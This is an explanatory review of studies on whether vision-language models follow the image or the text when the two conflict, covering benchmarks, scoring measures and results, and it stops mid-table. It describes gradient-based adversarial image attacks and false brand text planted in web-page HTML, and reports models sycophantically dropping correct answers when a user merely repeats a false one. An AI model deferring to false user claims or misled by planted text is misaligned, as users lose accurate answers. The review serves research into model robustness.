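# Which modality vision-language models trust when image and text conflict

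## What an image-text conflict is and how trust is measured

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes images and text as input and answers in text. People use such models to read scanned documents, browse websites and interpret medical scans, and in most of these jobs the image comes with text. An image-text conflict occurs when the image and its accompanying text support different answers to the same question. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, give the example of a photograph of a clear blue sky, a passage that describes the sky as overcast and grey, and a question about the sky's colour. A model follows the image if it answers "blue" and the text if it answers "grey". A model is said to "trust" text if its answers follow the text more often, or by a wider margin, when the two sources conflict.

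Conflicts between image and text reach working systems in several ways. Many applications use retrieval, in which software searches a document store or the web and adds what it finds to the model's input. A retrieved passage can look relevant and still be wrong about the picture. *MERRIN* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) contains 162 test questions for AI search agents, written around evidence from the live web without inventing any contradictions. Even so, 73.5% of the questions require an agent both to chain several facts together and to reconcile text, images, video or audio that disagree. In medicine, the written record beside a chest X-ray may be incomplete, inconsistent or out of date, and automatic retrieval can add old reports about a different part of the body (Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues, 2026, *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*).

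Some image-text conflicts are deliberate. *Words or Vision* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes phishing sites whose operators put a misleading brand name in the page's HTML, so that a detection system comparing the code with a screenshot identifies the wrong company. An attacker can exploit a model that follows text in this way, or one that follows images by tampering with the picture.

### How an image reaches the language model

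Most current vision-language models have three parts. A neural network called the vision encoder divides the picture into small patches and turns each one into a vector, a list of numbers that summarises what the patch shows. A projection module converts those vectors into the format the language model uses for words. The language model then processes them together with the text and produces the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), which covers a widely used family of open models, describes the projection module as a two-layer network that compresses each 2 × 2 block of patch vectors into a single visual token. In the previous generation, Qwen2.5-VL, the language model receives the converted vectors as input in the same way as word vectors, according to *A failure of Imagination* (2026).

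Inside the language model, attention moves information between tokens. For each position in the sequence, an attention head computes a weight for that position and every earlier one, then brings in a mixture of the information stored at those positions in proportion to the weights. Each layer has many heads working in parallel. At the position where the model is about to produce its answer, a head can therefore draw on an image patch of blue sky, the word "overcast", or both. The standard design has no separate component for deciding which source is right, so the same layers that do the rest of the processing also resolve any conflict.

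Some models depart from this layout. *Believing Is Seeing* (Vankadaru and DuTell, 2026) compares eleven open models with eight architectures. Llama-3.2-Vision keeps image features outside the token sequence, and its language layers read them through a separate attention step. Fuyu has no vision encoder and projects raw image patches directly into the language model, while Emu3 converts the image into discrete tokens that share a vocabulary with its text. A result from one design may not hold for another, so it is worth looking for effects that appear across several.

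### Three conflicts that studies often mix

The blue sky example is the most familiar type of conflict, between an image and a supplied passage. *Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Modality Conflict* (2025) sorts these conflicts by what the two sources disagree about: an object (the text mentions a cat and the picture shows only a dog), an attribute (a red apple in the text, a green one in the picture) or a relationship (a cat on the table, a cat on the floor). The passage in these tests is informative text, meaning text that itself supports an answer, unlike a bare question such as "What is in this picture?"

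A second type sets the image against the model's prior, the answer it leans towards from the question alone. Vankadaru and DuTell use a picture of a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder. Nothing in the prompt mentions a parrot, but a model trained on many descriptions of pirates may still answer "parrot". To check that the model has this prior, they count an item as a conflict only if the model prefers the expected answer when it receives no image. Of 500 candidate items from one of their sources, between 391 and 425 pass this check, depending on the model. A model that answers "parrot" has overridden the image without following any passage, so the result does not show text-following in the sense of the blue-sky test.

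The third comparison is between typed text and an image of the same text. In *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026) give the model a passage that contradicts what it has memorised, in one form or the other. They measure how often the model accepts the passage in each form, counting an acceptance only when all three sampled answers match. Their image-over-text gap is the image rate minus the text rate, divided by the sum of the two rates, times 100. If a model accepted the passage 60% of the time as an image and 50% of the time as typed text, the gap would be 10/110, or about +9. Image and text never conflict in this test, because the two forms have identical content and are shown in separate runs.

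Some experiments mix these types of conflict. Lee and colleagues also put a typed passage and a picture of a different passage into one prompt, while the model's memory supports a third answer. In *Which Source Wins?* (2026), Ghosh, Gupta and Wang pair a picture of one arithmetic problem with the text of another. If the pictured problem's answer is 18 and the typed problem's is 3, for example, the model's answer shows which one it followed. In a separate test, they pair each of 229 charts with a written report that supports a different figure. The arithmetic pictures contain only writing, whereas the charts have bars and axes to interpret. In *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (2026), a typed false statement always contradicts the model's memory, but the prompt identifies the celebrity, building or artwork either by name or by photograph. The photograph only identifies the subject, so it supports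 neither the statement nor the model's memory.

Without these distinctions, two correct findings can seem to contradict each other. One study could report that a model prefers text because it follows a typed passage over a photograph, while another reports that the same model prefers images because it accepts a screenshot of that passage more readily than the typed version.

### Counting answers

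For an image against a passage, the most common measure is the text preference ratio of Deng and colleagues. They ask each question three times: with the image alone, with the text alone and with both. They keep only the questions on which the image-only and text-only answers differ, because agreement between the two would make it impossible to tell which source the combined answer came from. Among the questions that remain, p_txt is the share on which the combined answer matches the text-only answer, and p_img is the share on which it matches the image-only answer. Then

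text preference ratio = p_txt / (p_txt + p_img).

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, and its image-only and text-only answers match on 20 of them. Excluding those leaves 80 conflicts. The model follows the text on 48 of these (60%), the image on 24 (30%) and neither on 8 (10%). The ratio of text-following answers to all answers that follow either the text or the image is 48/72, or 67%.

That figure leaves out the eight "neither" answers. A second model that followed the text on 20 questions, the image on 10 and neither on 50 would also score 67%, though it behaves quite differently. Its 50 "neither" answers might be mistakes, refusals, blends such as "partly cloudy", or remarks that the picture and the passage disagree. That last response may be exactly what a user wants. Ghosh and colleagues record more detail by sorting answers into image-following, text-following, neither, ambiguous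 and invalid. They also report how many answers are "decidable", meaning that they match exactly one source. They did not analyse Phi-3.5-Vision's choices on the chart conflicts because it gave so few decidable answers there.

The ratio also doesn't measure how convincing each source was on its own. A passage usually states its answer outright, while a picture needs interpretation, so a model that reads pictures poorly will score as text-following even if it weighs both sources fairly. Deng and colleagues include accurate passages as well as false ones, so a model that misreads the picture can improve its answer by following a correct passage, which also raises the ratio. A ratio above one half is therefore not enough to establish text bias, a tendency to follow the text in more conflicts than its reliability warrants. The high ratios that led Deng and colleagues to speak of "blind faith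 in text" show that models often follow the text, but they don't explain why.

Studies of the prior mostly report an image win rate, the share of conflicts in which the model gives the image's answer. In the example above, it would be 24/80, or 30%. This and the 67% don't add up to 100% because the image win rate includes the "neither" answers in its denominator. Vankadaru and DuTell avoid the problem by scoring only the two candidate answers and recording which scores higher, so no conflict counts as "neither".

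### Measuring preference by degrees

A count treats a narrow preference and an overwhelming one alike. Language models assign a probability to every possible next token, however, and from these researchers can compute a graded measure, the log-odds:

log-odds = ln [ P(text's answer) / P(image's answer) ].

Log-odds of zero mean no preference, positive values favour the text's answer, and negative values favour the image's. (Vankadaru and DuTell subtract the other way round, so a positive margin in their work favours the image.) Suppose a model gives the text's answer, "grey", a probability of 0.55 and the image's answer, "blue", 0.45. The log-odds are 0.20. If someone blurs the photograph and the probabilities become 0.90 and 0.10, the log-odds rise to 2.20. Counting answers would give "text" both times and not show the change. This is why Ghosh and colleagues adopted a graded measure, as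 several of their models already favoured the text before any blurring.

Log-odds also show how much each source contributes. Barua and colleagues measure a model's preference with the question alone, with the passage alone and with the image alone. The question-only value is the model's prior. They subtract it from each of the other two values to get that source's evidence strength, which is how far the source shifts the model's preference.

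| Input | P("grey") | P("blue") | Log-odds | Change from question alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.20 | 0.80 | −1.39 | – |
| Question and passage | 0.90 | 0.10 | +2.20 | +3.58 |
| Question and image | 0.02 | 0.98 | −3.89 | −2.51 |

The model is more confident in its answer when given the image alone than when given the passage alone. But the passage is the stronger evidence because it shifts the model's answer further, since the model already leaned towards "blue" before it received the photograph. When both sources are present, a preference for "grey" could come from that stronger evidence or from a tendency to weight text more heavily. Barua and colleagues fit an additive rule to tell the two apart.

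This measure also has weaknesses. Long answers have lower probabilities than short ones because they contain more tokens, so researchers usually average over tokens, which only partly corrects the distortion. Probabilities also depend on exact wording. Gemma 3, an open model from Google, tends to begin its reply with "No" and gives almost no probability to a lower-case "no", so a careless comparison would measure capitalisation as well as preference. Barua and colleagues reduced the problem by starting the model's reply with "The answer is". Some models, including the commercial ones that Ghosh and colleagues tested, do not provide the scoring access that their method needs, so researchers can only count those models' answers.

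Log-odds do not always predict the answer a user receives. Ghosh and colleagues found that the sign of their measure matched the generated choice in 75.4% of 26,893 decidable cases. When Barua and colleagues let models reason before picking one of two options, the log-odds matched the pick in 75% to 82% of cases across four models. Agreement was higher, at 82% to 94%, in the third of cases with the strongest preferences. Log-odds near zero are therefore a poor guide to any single answer, though they can still be used to detect a shift across many answers.

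### Images altered to deceive

An adversarial image is one that someone has altered on purpose, often imperceptibly, to make a model err. An untargeted attack aims for any wrong output, while a targeted attack aims for a specific one. The attacker works within a perturbation budget, the largest change allowed to each pixel. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) use budgets such as 8/255, which lets each colour value change by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Attackers commonly use gradient-based optimisation to find a harmful change. They choose a loss, a number that measures how far the model's output is from a reference answer, and calculate how a tiny change in each pixel would alter it. They then shift the pixels slightly to raise the loss for the correct answer (in an untargeted attack) or lower it for the attacker's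 chosen answer (in a targeted one), trim any change that exceeds the budget, and repeat. As Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026) explain in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, the gradient calculation requires access to the model's internals. Attackers without that access query the model repeatedly, or build the image against another model and hope that it also works on the target.

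The changes can be very small. Schlarmann and Hein (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, used a targeted attack with a budget of 1/255 to make OpenFlamingo, an early open model, output a caption they had chosen. Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, made a model describe a military tank as an ambulance. They optimised against the vision encoder alone, with a budget of 0.05 of the brightness range, or about 13/255. At that budget, their untargeted attacks succeeded at least 93% of the time on each of four models, while their targeted attacks succeeded between 2% and 41% of the time, so a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing the type of attack.

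Zini and colleagues asked the models only for a one-sentence description of the picture. The prompt contained no passage that could conflict with the image, so the test could not measure which of the two a model trusts. The blue-sky test includes a conflicting passage, but its photograph has not been altered. A model that trusts a passage over an ordinary photograph may still be fooled by an optimised image, which may supply far stronger evidence. A passage also can't offer protection when the prompt contains only a question. And a model may follow text merely because it reads pictures poorly, which would not make its encoder any harder to attack. Experiments would need to measure both trust in text and resistance to altered images to show whether the two are linked.

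## Tests that put a false passage beside the image

The main evidence for text bias comes from tests that give a model an ordinary picture with a false description of it. Because the picture is unaltered, these tests measure whether the model favors the text or the image, not how well it resists adversarial images.

### Ten models, four kinds of image

The phrase "blind faith in text" comes from a 5,500-question test that Deng and colleagues built. It includes 1,000 everyday questions about photographs, taken from a standard set called VQAv2, 1,000 questions about scanned documents, and 1,000 math problems with figures. The remaining 2,500 questions show a screenshot of a web page and ask which brand it belongs to.

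Each image appears with three kinds of text. For the photographs, documents and figures, OpenAI's GPT-4o received the correct answer and wrote a matching passage that supports it and a corrupted passage that supports a wrong answer. For example, one photograph shows a pizza with green pepper on it, and the question is which green vegetable it is. The matching passage mentions green pepper slices, and the corrupted one mentions broccoli florets. The third text is irrelevant, in this case a Wikipedia extract about a Kentucky lawyer. The prompt also includes a warning that the text may contain errors.

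The ten models reacted very differently. These are the results for seven of them on the photographs, where the last two columns give the text preference ratio, the text's share of the answers that follow either source:

| Model | Accuracy, image alone | Accuracy, image and false passage | Ratio, false passage | Ratio, matching passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 66.9% | 68.2% | 9.6% | 49.9% |
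| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 70.8% | 27.1% | 69.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 85.5% | 50.8% | 29.2% | 13.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.8% | 51.6% | 52.4% | 89.2% |
| Molmo-7B-D | 76.3% | 49.3% | 59.4% | 88.3% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 83.0% | 42.9% | 67.6% | 79.1% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 79.5% | 28.7% | 85.5% | 86.3% |

"Blind faith" fairly describes LLaVA-NeXT-7B, an open model that followed the text about equally often whether it was true or false. It doesn't describe Claude Sonnet, which followed correct passages about half the time but false ones in only a tenth of the conflicts it decided. Claude Sonnet could evidently distinguish many of the correct passages from the false ones. Following a correct passage usually repairs a misreading of the picture.

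Models also relied more on the text when the image was harder to read. Claude Sonnet answered 87% of the document questions correctly from the image alone, and its ratio under false text was 3%. On the mathematical figures, it answered only 56% correctly from the image alone, and its ratio was 29%. GPT-4o's ratio rose from 18% to 49% between the same two tasks. The ratio rose for every model except the three LLaVA-NeXT models, which had trouble with both kinds of image.

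The web-page test comes closest to a real attack, though the attack is in the text. Deng and colleagues inserted a sentence into the page's HTML declaring it the official site of an invented company, "MobrisPremier". Molmo-7B-D's accuracy fell from 87.4% to 41.4%. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet lost no accuracy, and their ratios were below 1%. But this test was easier to pass than the ones with photographs, because the prompt told the models to treat the screenshot as the primary source and mentioned possible adversarial attacks. In the example that Deng and colleagues print, the rest of the HTML also names the real brand, Adobe, so the text supports both answers. Text can also lower accuracy without making a false claim. When unrelated Wikipedia sentences replaced the HTML, LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy dropped from 78.6% to 16.3%.

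Qwen2-VL-7B is the exception in the table. It lost 34.7 points of accuracy on the photographs, although its ratio was only 29%. The difference comes from the "neither" answers, which the ratio leaves out. There were many of these because Deng and colleagues counted a match only if the wording was identical. If every answer had matched one source or the other, the model could have changed its image-only answer on at most 29% of the questions, and so lost at most 29 points. At least 8% of its answers must therefore have matched neither source.

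Many of those answers probably followed the text in slightly different words. If a model answers "broccoli florets" when it has only the passage and "broccoli" when it also has the image, the passage has misled it, but exact matching counts the answer as neither. A low ratio therefore doesn't prove that a model resists false text, and it should be read together with the loss of accuracy.

### What makes a model follow the text more or less

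Deng and colleagues then varied the conditions, mostly with the photographs. Instructions had little effect. Qwen2-VL-7B's average ratio was 14.2% when they told it to focus on the image and 16.8% when they told it to focus on the text. Model size helped somewhat. Under false text, the ratio fell from 85.5% for the LLaVA-NeXT model with 7 billion parameters to 74.4% at 13 billion and 67.6% at 34 billion. But the gap between the ratios for matching and false passages was about 12 points for both of the larger models, so the largest followed text less without getting better at distinguishing matching passages from false ones.

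The passage's relevance to the question also mattered. Deng and colleagues used a standard keyword-search method to select the Wikipedia passages that best matched each question's wording, though none was related to the image. Molmo-7B-D's ratio exceeded 10% for the top-ranked passage. This is a realistic danger for retrieval systems, which choose passages in much the same way. Order mattered too, at least in Phi-3.5, a small open model from Microsoft, which followed the text more when it came before the image. Later studies have examined order in more detail.

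The most revealing factor is certainty, which Deng and colleagues measured as the probability a model gave its answer when it had only the image and when it had only the text. Models mostly followed the text when they were sure of the text's answer and unsure of the image's, and mostly followed the image in the opposite case. When both certainties were low, they often gave an answer that matched neither source. This suggests that some text-following comes from the strength of the evidence rather than a blanket preference for text. However, Deng and colleagues only sorted existing questions by certainty, and those questions may differ in other ways. Barua and colleagues test the effect of evidence strength directly by blurring the picture and replacing words in the passage.

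Additional training worked far better than instructions. Deng and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-NeXT-7B on 1,000 examples, divided equally among text-only tasks, plain image questions, and image questions with matching, false or irrelevant passages. Its accuracy on photographs with false passages rose from 28.7% to 71.3%, while its accuracy with matching passages fell from 92.3% to 87.6%. The benefit carried over to documents, where accuracy with false passages rose from 10.0% to 42.8%, but barely to the mathematical problems, where it rose from 19.7% to 23.5%. So few examples can't have taught the model much about seeing, which means it must already have been able to read many of these pictures and learned to rely on them.

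### Does the training data explain it?

A language model learns from enormous amounts of text before its developers connect it to a vision encoder. Deng and colleagues suggest that this imbalance causes text bias, and they support the idea with a theorem. Suppose that training pools N text-only examples with M examples that combine image and text, and finds the parameters with the lowest average loss over the whole pool. With high probability, the expected loss on new examples then stays below these limits, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors:

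text-only loss ≤ A_txt + [M / (N + M)] × C + S

image-text loss ≤ A_mul + [N / (N + M)] × C + S

Here A is the lowest loss the model could reach on that kind of data if it had nothing else to learn. C is the cross-modal error, the largest gap between the losses on the two kinds of data under any permitted setting of the parameters. S is a sampling error that shrinks as the pool grows. If there are 99 text-only examples for every image-text example, the limit for text includes 1% of C and the limit for image-text data includes 99% of it, which roughly means that training favors the more common kind of data.

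The theorem assumes that the examples are drawn independently from two fixed distributions, that the model's weights stay within certain bounds, and that the loss is bounded and never changes abruptly. It also assumes a single round of training on the pooled data, whereas developers usually train the language model first and add images later.

Even if all of this held, the result would fall well short of explaining text bias. Both formulas are upper limits, and a higher limit doesn't mean that the actual loss is higher. A higher loss on image-text data also doesn't imply that the model will follow the text in a conflict. The theorem doesn't involve conflicting inputs, and a model that guessed whenever a picture was difficult would also satisfy it. The imbalance also can't account for the differences between models, because all ten build on language models that learned mostly from text, yet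 their ratios on the photographs range from 10% to 86%.

Two experiments give weak support to the theory that models trust text because of the proportion of text in their training. When Deng and colleagues left the text-only examples out of their fine-tuning set, the model tended to reject all text, even when it was accurate, as the theory predicts. In *When Words Speak Louder than Images*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models fill a blank in a sentence about a picture. In all five open models they tested, the more strongly a model preferred a wrong word before it received the picture, the less often it found the right one afterwards. The language model is clearly a source of errors, but neither experiment changed the proportion of text in the original training, so neither shows that the proportion is the cause.

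### Persuasion on questions that every model can answer

A model that can't read a picture has a good reason to rely on the passage. To rule this out, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?*, gave eleven models 2,000 multiple-choice questions about photographs and kept the 920 that all eleven answered correctly. For each question, they chose the wrong option that the models had found most plausible and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro write messages arguing for it. The resulting dataset, ConText-VQA, uses four styles of persuasion: simple repetition of the false answer, logical appeals that misinterpret details of the picture, appeals to credibility written as if by an expert, and emotional appeals that use evocative language.

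A single message lowered average accuracy from 100% to 51.7%. The models again differed widely. GPT-4o mini kept 16% of its correct answers and Gemini 2.5 Flash 27%, while GPT-4o kept 70% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 85%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had written the messages, so its lead may partly reflect familiarity with its own arguments. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones from the same family. For example, Qwen2.5-VL kept 30% with 3 billion parameters and 64% with 7 billion. When Zhang and colleagues instead gave GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL-7B neutral paragraphs of the same length, accuracy stayed close to 100%, so the length of the messages did not cause the drop.

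GPT-4o had the most surprising results by style, keeping between 80% and 87% of its answers against the three styles that offer some sort of argument but only 26% against repetition. Repeating an answer adds no evidence about the picture, so GPT-4o can't have been weighing the two sources when it changed its answers. It was more likely deferring to the user, which researchers call sycophancy. The passages in Deng and colleagues' test describe the scene and come with a warning, whereas the messages in ConText-VQA tell the model that its answer is wrong. ConText-VQA's average drop therefore reflects both trust in text and willingness to agree.

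The false message changed the answer in 48% of cases when the question asked the model to recognise an object, and in 78% when the question required reasoning or outside knowledge. The models had answered all of these questions correctly before the false message was added, but the picture supports some of the answers less directly than others.

Zhang and colleagues also continued the conversation for up to four rounds. The second message usually lowered accuracy by less than another ten points. Accuracy could only fall across rounds, because they stopped questioning a model about an item once it had adopted the false answer. A system prompt asking the model to check its answer against the image raised average accuracy after the first message by 4 to 9 points in the four commercial models, but GPT-4o mini still reached only 23%.

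### Unusual pictures and misleading prompts

A model's prior can override an unusual picture with no false text at all. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *V-FAT*, try to separate this from the effect of a misleading prompt. Their 4,026 test items come in three levels. Level 1 pairs an atypical picture, such as an object in the wrong colour, with a neutral question. Level 2 pairs an ordinary picture with a prompt that asserts something false about it. Level 3 combines an atypical picture with a prompt that asserts what one would normally expect. Six of the twelve models scored as follows on the multiple-choice version:

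| Model | Level 1: atypical picture | Level 2: misleading prompt | Level 3: both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.1% | 78.8% | 95.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 80.5% | 85.4% | 82.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 77.5% | 83.1% | 77.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.2% | 59.6% | 55.0% |
| Seed 1.6 | 62.3% | 69.9% | 50.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 54.0% | 46.4% | 40.4% |

The fairest comparison is between levels 1 and 3, since both use atypical pictures and only level 3 adds a misleading prompt. The prompt lowered the scores of Claude Haiku 4.5, Seed 1.6 and Gemma 3 by between 11 and 14 points. It made almost no difference to GPT-5.1, and the other two models scored slightly higher with it. Level 2 is harder to interpret because no condition pairs an ordinary picture with a neutral question, so one can't tell how many of the errors at level 2 come from the false prompt.

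The question format also changed the results. Qwen2.5-VL-72B's score at level 2 fell from 85.4% to 56.0% when models had to write their own answers. Across the benchmark, however, models gave the false answer in only 17% of open items, compared with 32% of multiple-choice ones, so the lower score doesn't mean that the model followed the text more. A third of the open answers were neither correct nor the suggested error. Multiple choice repeats the false answer as one of the options, which may inflate text-following in ConText-VQA too.

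Wang and colleagues suggest that step-by-step reasoning can make models perform worse, since the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-8B scored 74.7% on multiple choice and the standard version scored 77.2%. This is weak evidence because the 2.5-point gap comes from only one pair of models.

### More recent tests

All the models discussed so far date from 2024 and 2025, and developers have since replaced most of them. Lai and Huang's *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* (2026) tested six models in April and May 2026, but most of them, including GPT-5.1, also date from 2025. The study paired each of 499 pictures of strange scenes with a sentence, written by Gemini 3 Flash, that described what one would normally expect to see. GPT-5.1 answered in line with the false sentence in 92% of cases, and its accuracy fell from 26.3% with the image alone to 7.9%. The standard version of Qwen3-VL-235B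 followed the sentence in only 14% of cases.

The other five models were more accurate with the false sentence than without it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 8.6% to 52.3%. The prompt with the false sentence also included an instruction to prioritize the image, which the image-only prompt lacked, so the instruction may explain much of the gain. Lai and Huang also suggest that vague or mild false text can help by directing the model to the relevant part of the scene. GPT-5.1 scored 48.3% with a moderately worded version of the false sentence, and its accuracy fell sharply only when the sentence gave a detailed alternative account.

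Who wrote the false sentences made an even bigger difference. When GPT-4o rewrote them for 100 of the strange pictures, GPT-5.1 reached 68.0% accuracy, close to its 65.6% on the similarly designed open questions at level 3 of V-FAT. A benchmark whose false passages all come from one writer can therefore make the same model look almost helpless or fairly robust, depending on who wrote them.

GPT-5.1 did best, with 84.2% accuracy, when it described the picture before receiving the sentence and a second call to the model then weighed the description against the sentence. When the model saw the sentence while describing the picture, the same procedure gave 63.7%. The false text had evidently affected the description as well as the final choice. Withholding the sentence during the description slightly hurt Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model.

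The newest results, from November 2026, are in *MM-SystemOneBias* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which added short false claims to practical tasks such as navigating websites, checking whether a robot had succeeded and spotting defective products. When models answered immediately, without reasoning, a false claim turned a right answer into a wrong one in 29% of cases for Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, 22% for Google's Gemma 4 12B and 52% for the small Qwen3.5-4B.

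Those figures are for false descriptions of the image. When the added text instead gave a wrong verdict on the task and attributed it to a user, an earlier system or a software tool, the error rates rose to 47%, 35% and 61%. As with GPT-4o and repetition, a bare verdict misled the models more often than a claim about the picture did. Not every changed answer reflects trust in the text, though, since irrelevant background information alone changed 13% of Qwen3.8-27B's decisions.

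Text-following therefore persists in recent open models of moderate size, at least when they answer without reasoning. Neither study covers the strongest commercial systems of late 2026.

### How fair is the contest?

In nearly all of these tests, an answer is easier to get from the passage than from the image. A model can simply copy "broccoli florets" from the text, but to get "green pepper" from the photograph it has to find the vegetable, distinguish it from similar ones and name it. GPT-4o also wrote the passages from the question and answer, so they contain a direct answer and nothing that might distract from it.

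In Deng and colleagues' test, GPT-4o answered 90% of the photograph questions correctly when given only the matching passage and 78% when given only the picture. Claude Sonnet scored 84% and 67%. Even a model that weighed both sources fairly would therefore sometimes answer from a false passage, especially since matching passages were as common as corrupted ones in this test. A fairer test would use passages from which the model must infer the answer, or pictures that show it unmistakably.

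Difficulty reading the image does not explain all the errors, however. The models in ConText-VQA had already answered every question correctly. Li and colleagues tested this more directly with eight models designed to choose among fixed answers. They presented each false claim separately and asked whether it was true of the image. The models rejected 86% of the claims, but still made errors on the full task in 22% of the cases where they had rejected the claim, compared with 55% where they had accepted it. Instructing the models to examine the image first reduced the 22% to 15%, so at least some of the errors came from models that could correctly identify the claim as false.

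Most of these tests also run each conflict in only one direction, so they can't show whether a model that answers "broccoli" is following the passage or is just inclined to say "broccoli". *The Illusion of Grounding* (2026) separates the two by swapping the concepts in the image and the text. A model that follows the text should then change its answer, while one that favours a concept should keep it. Among four open models, between 28% and 41% of the pairs showed a preference for a concept. LLaVA-1.6 looked strongly biased towards text in the ordinary test, but only about 41% of its pairs showed real text-following, and about the same share showed a preference for a concept.

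## Tests in which models favour the image or switch sides

In the tests described so far, a model could usually copy its answer from the passage but had to work it out from the picture. Pezeshkpour, Aminnaseri and Hruschka (2025), in *Mixed Signals*, built conflicts in which the text is sometimes the harder source. In one set, the model must find the roots of a polynomial, the values of x at which it equals zero. The image shows the curve with its roots marked in red, and the text gives a formula in which the researchers changed one root. Another set asks whether two points in a network are connected. The image is a drawing of the network, and the text is a table of its links. The other three sets cover whether a function is convex or concave, questions in physics and chemistry, and the positions of objects in photographs.

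Their bias value is the percentage of image-following answers minus the percentage of text-following ones, so positive numbers favour the image:

| Task | Qwen2-VL-7B | Qwen2-VL-72B | Llama-3.2-90B | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network links | +37.5 | +38.2 | −7.8 | +23.4 | +52.3 |
| Convexity | −7.8 | −39.8 | −53.9 | −53.5 | −65.2 |
| Polynomial roots | −44.4 | −29.0 | −29.4 | +56.8 | +42.3 |
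| Science | +6.0 | −44.4 | −46.4 | −42.4 | +19.1 |
| Object positions | −71.9 | −74.4 | −71.9 | −54.9 | +6.9 |

The models favoured text in 16 of the 25 cells, but several of the exceptions are large. Their preference also shifted with difficulty. They relied heavily on the formula for polynomials of degree 1, such as 2x − 6, and moved towards the plot from degree 2 upwards. They tended to follow the table for networks with few links, but most followed only the drawing when there were 32 links or more.

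The models' accuracy with one source at a time suggests why. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the two models that favoured the plot, were far more accurate at finding the roots from the plot (98.8% and 96.8%) than from the formula (34.7% and 38.6%). Llama-3.2-90B and Qwen2-VL-72B did poorly with both sources and slightly worse with the plot. A higher degree makes the algebra harder, but the roots are still marked in red on the plot, so the shift towards the image may only mean that models use whichever source lets them find the roots.

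Difficulty in the picture has the opposite effect. In *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026), the prompt gave a wrong number of objects, and as the true number in the picture rose, models stopped correcting the prompt. Barua and colleagues found that, with clean inputs, the small model Qwen3.5-4B leaned towards the image on scanned documents and towards the text on RealworldQA, a set of questions about everyday scenes.

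A model's accuracy with each modality doesn't fully explain which one it favours, though. GPT-4o was about equally accurate with text and image on convexity (94.1% and 92.5%) and on network links (92.9% and 96.0%). Yet it favoured the text by 65 points on convexity and the image by 52 points on network links.

The network results for the two Qwen2-VL models call for more caution. Both answered about half of these yes-or-no questions correctly from the drawing, as they would by guessing. Pezeshkpour and colleagues changed only the text and counted only questions that a model had answered correctly before the change. A model that always said "connected" would keep its answer after the change and be counted as following the image, even though it used neither source.

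Pezeshkpour and colleagues also asked the models to report a mismatch instead of choosing one source. Half of the test pairs agreed, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. With the best of three prompting methods, GPT-4o reached between 72% and 87%, depending on the task. Qwen2-VL-72B stayed between 49% and 55% on the three mathematical tasks with every method. A model like that rarely detects the conflict, so it is hardly choosing between two claims when it follows one source.

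### The same passage, typed or as an image

Lee and colleagues instead kept the content identical, showing 13 models a passage either as typed text or as a picture of that text, in black letters on a white background. To find out what each model would answer from memory, they first asked it each multiple-choice question five times without a passage, and kept the question only if all five answers agreed. They then chose a passage that contradicted that answer. If the answer was wrong, the passage was the true one.

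The questions come from two sets, ConflictQA and NQ-SWAP. In ConflictQA, a language model wrote a separate passage for each competing answer. NQ-SWAP uses real reference passages in which another name replaces the answer. The memory check left Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 1,198 of 9,544 questions in ConflictQA and 3,205 of 4,746 in NQ-SWAP.

The image-over-text gap (G) compares how often a model accepts a passage as an image and as typed text. It ranges from −100, when the model accepts only typed passages, to +100, when it accepts only those shown as images.

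With one passage at a time, nine of the 13 models had a positive gap on each question set, meaning they favoured the image. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest gap, at +42.9 on ConflictQA and +22.6 on NQ-SWAP. GPT-5.4 had +15.3 and +3.8. GPT-4o switched from +9.8 on ConflictQA to −14.7 on NQ-SWAP, and both LLaVA models favoured typed text on both sets. The other eight open models all fell between −2 and +5 on ConflictQA. Calling this a general image preference therefore overstates what is mostly a strong effect in one model.

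Because G divides by the sum of the two acceptance rates, it doesn't show how often a model accepts passages. G and the difference in percentage points together imply that, on ConflictQA, Claude accepted about 53% of passages shown as images and 21% of typed ones, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B accepted about 89% and 82%. Qwen accepted most passages in both forms, which left little room for a difference between them. Claude mostly answered from memory when the contradicting passage was typed. This test can't show whether Claude trusts images more or has learned to be more sceptical of typed claims.

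Poor reading is an unlikely cause. Lee and colleagues had three open models, including LLaVA, transcribe the pictures, and the transcripts matched the originals almost perfectly. Colouring all of the text red or the whole background yellow changed little, but highlighting only the answer had a much larger effect.

Whether a passage was an image or typed text affected answers even when the two didn't conflict. In a retrieval test, the researchers placed a correct passage among nine irrelevant typed ones. When the correct passage was in the middle of the list, presenting it as an image instead of text improved Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers by 6.6 points on a measure of overlap with the reference answer. This may be because a single image stands out among typed passages.

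### Two passages in one prompt

For the three-way conflicts, in which a typed passage, a pictured one and the model's memory all support different answers, Lee and colleagues ran every pair in both orders. They also swapped which passage was the picture, so neither answer had an advantage. These are results for nine of the models on ConflictQA, where the last column gives the share of items on which reversing the order changed which passage the model followed:

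| Model | G, image first | G, text first | Items that flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
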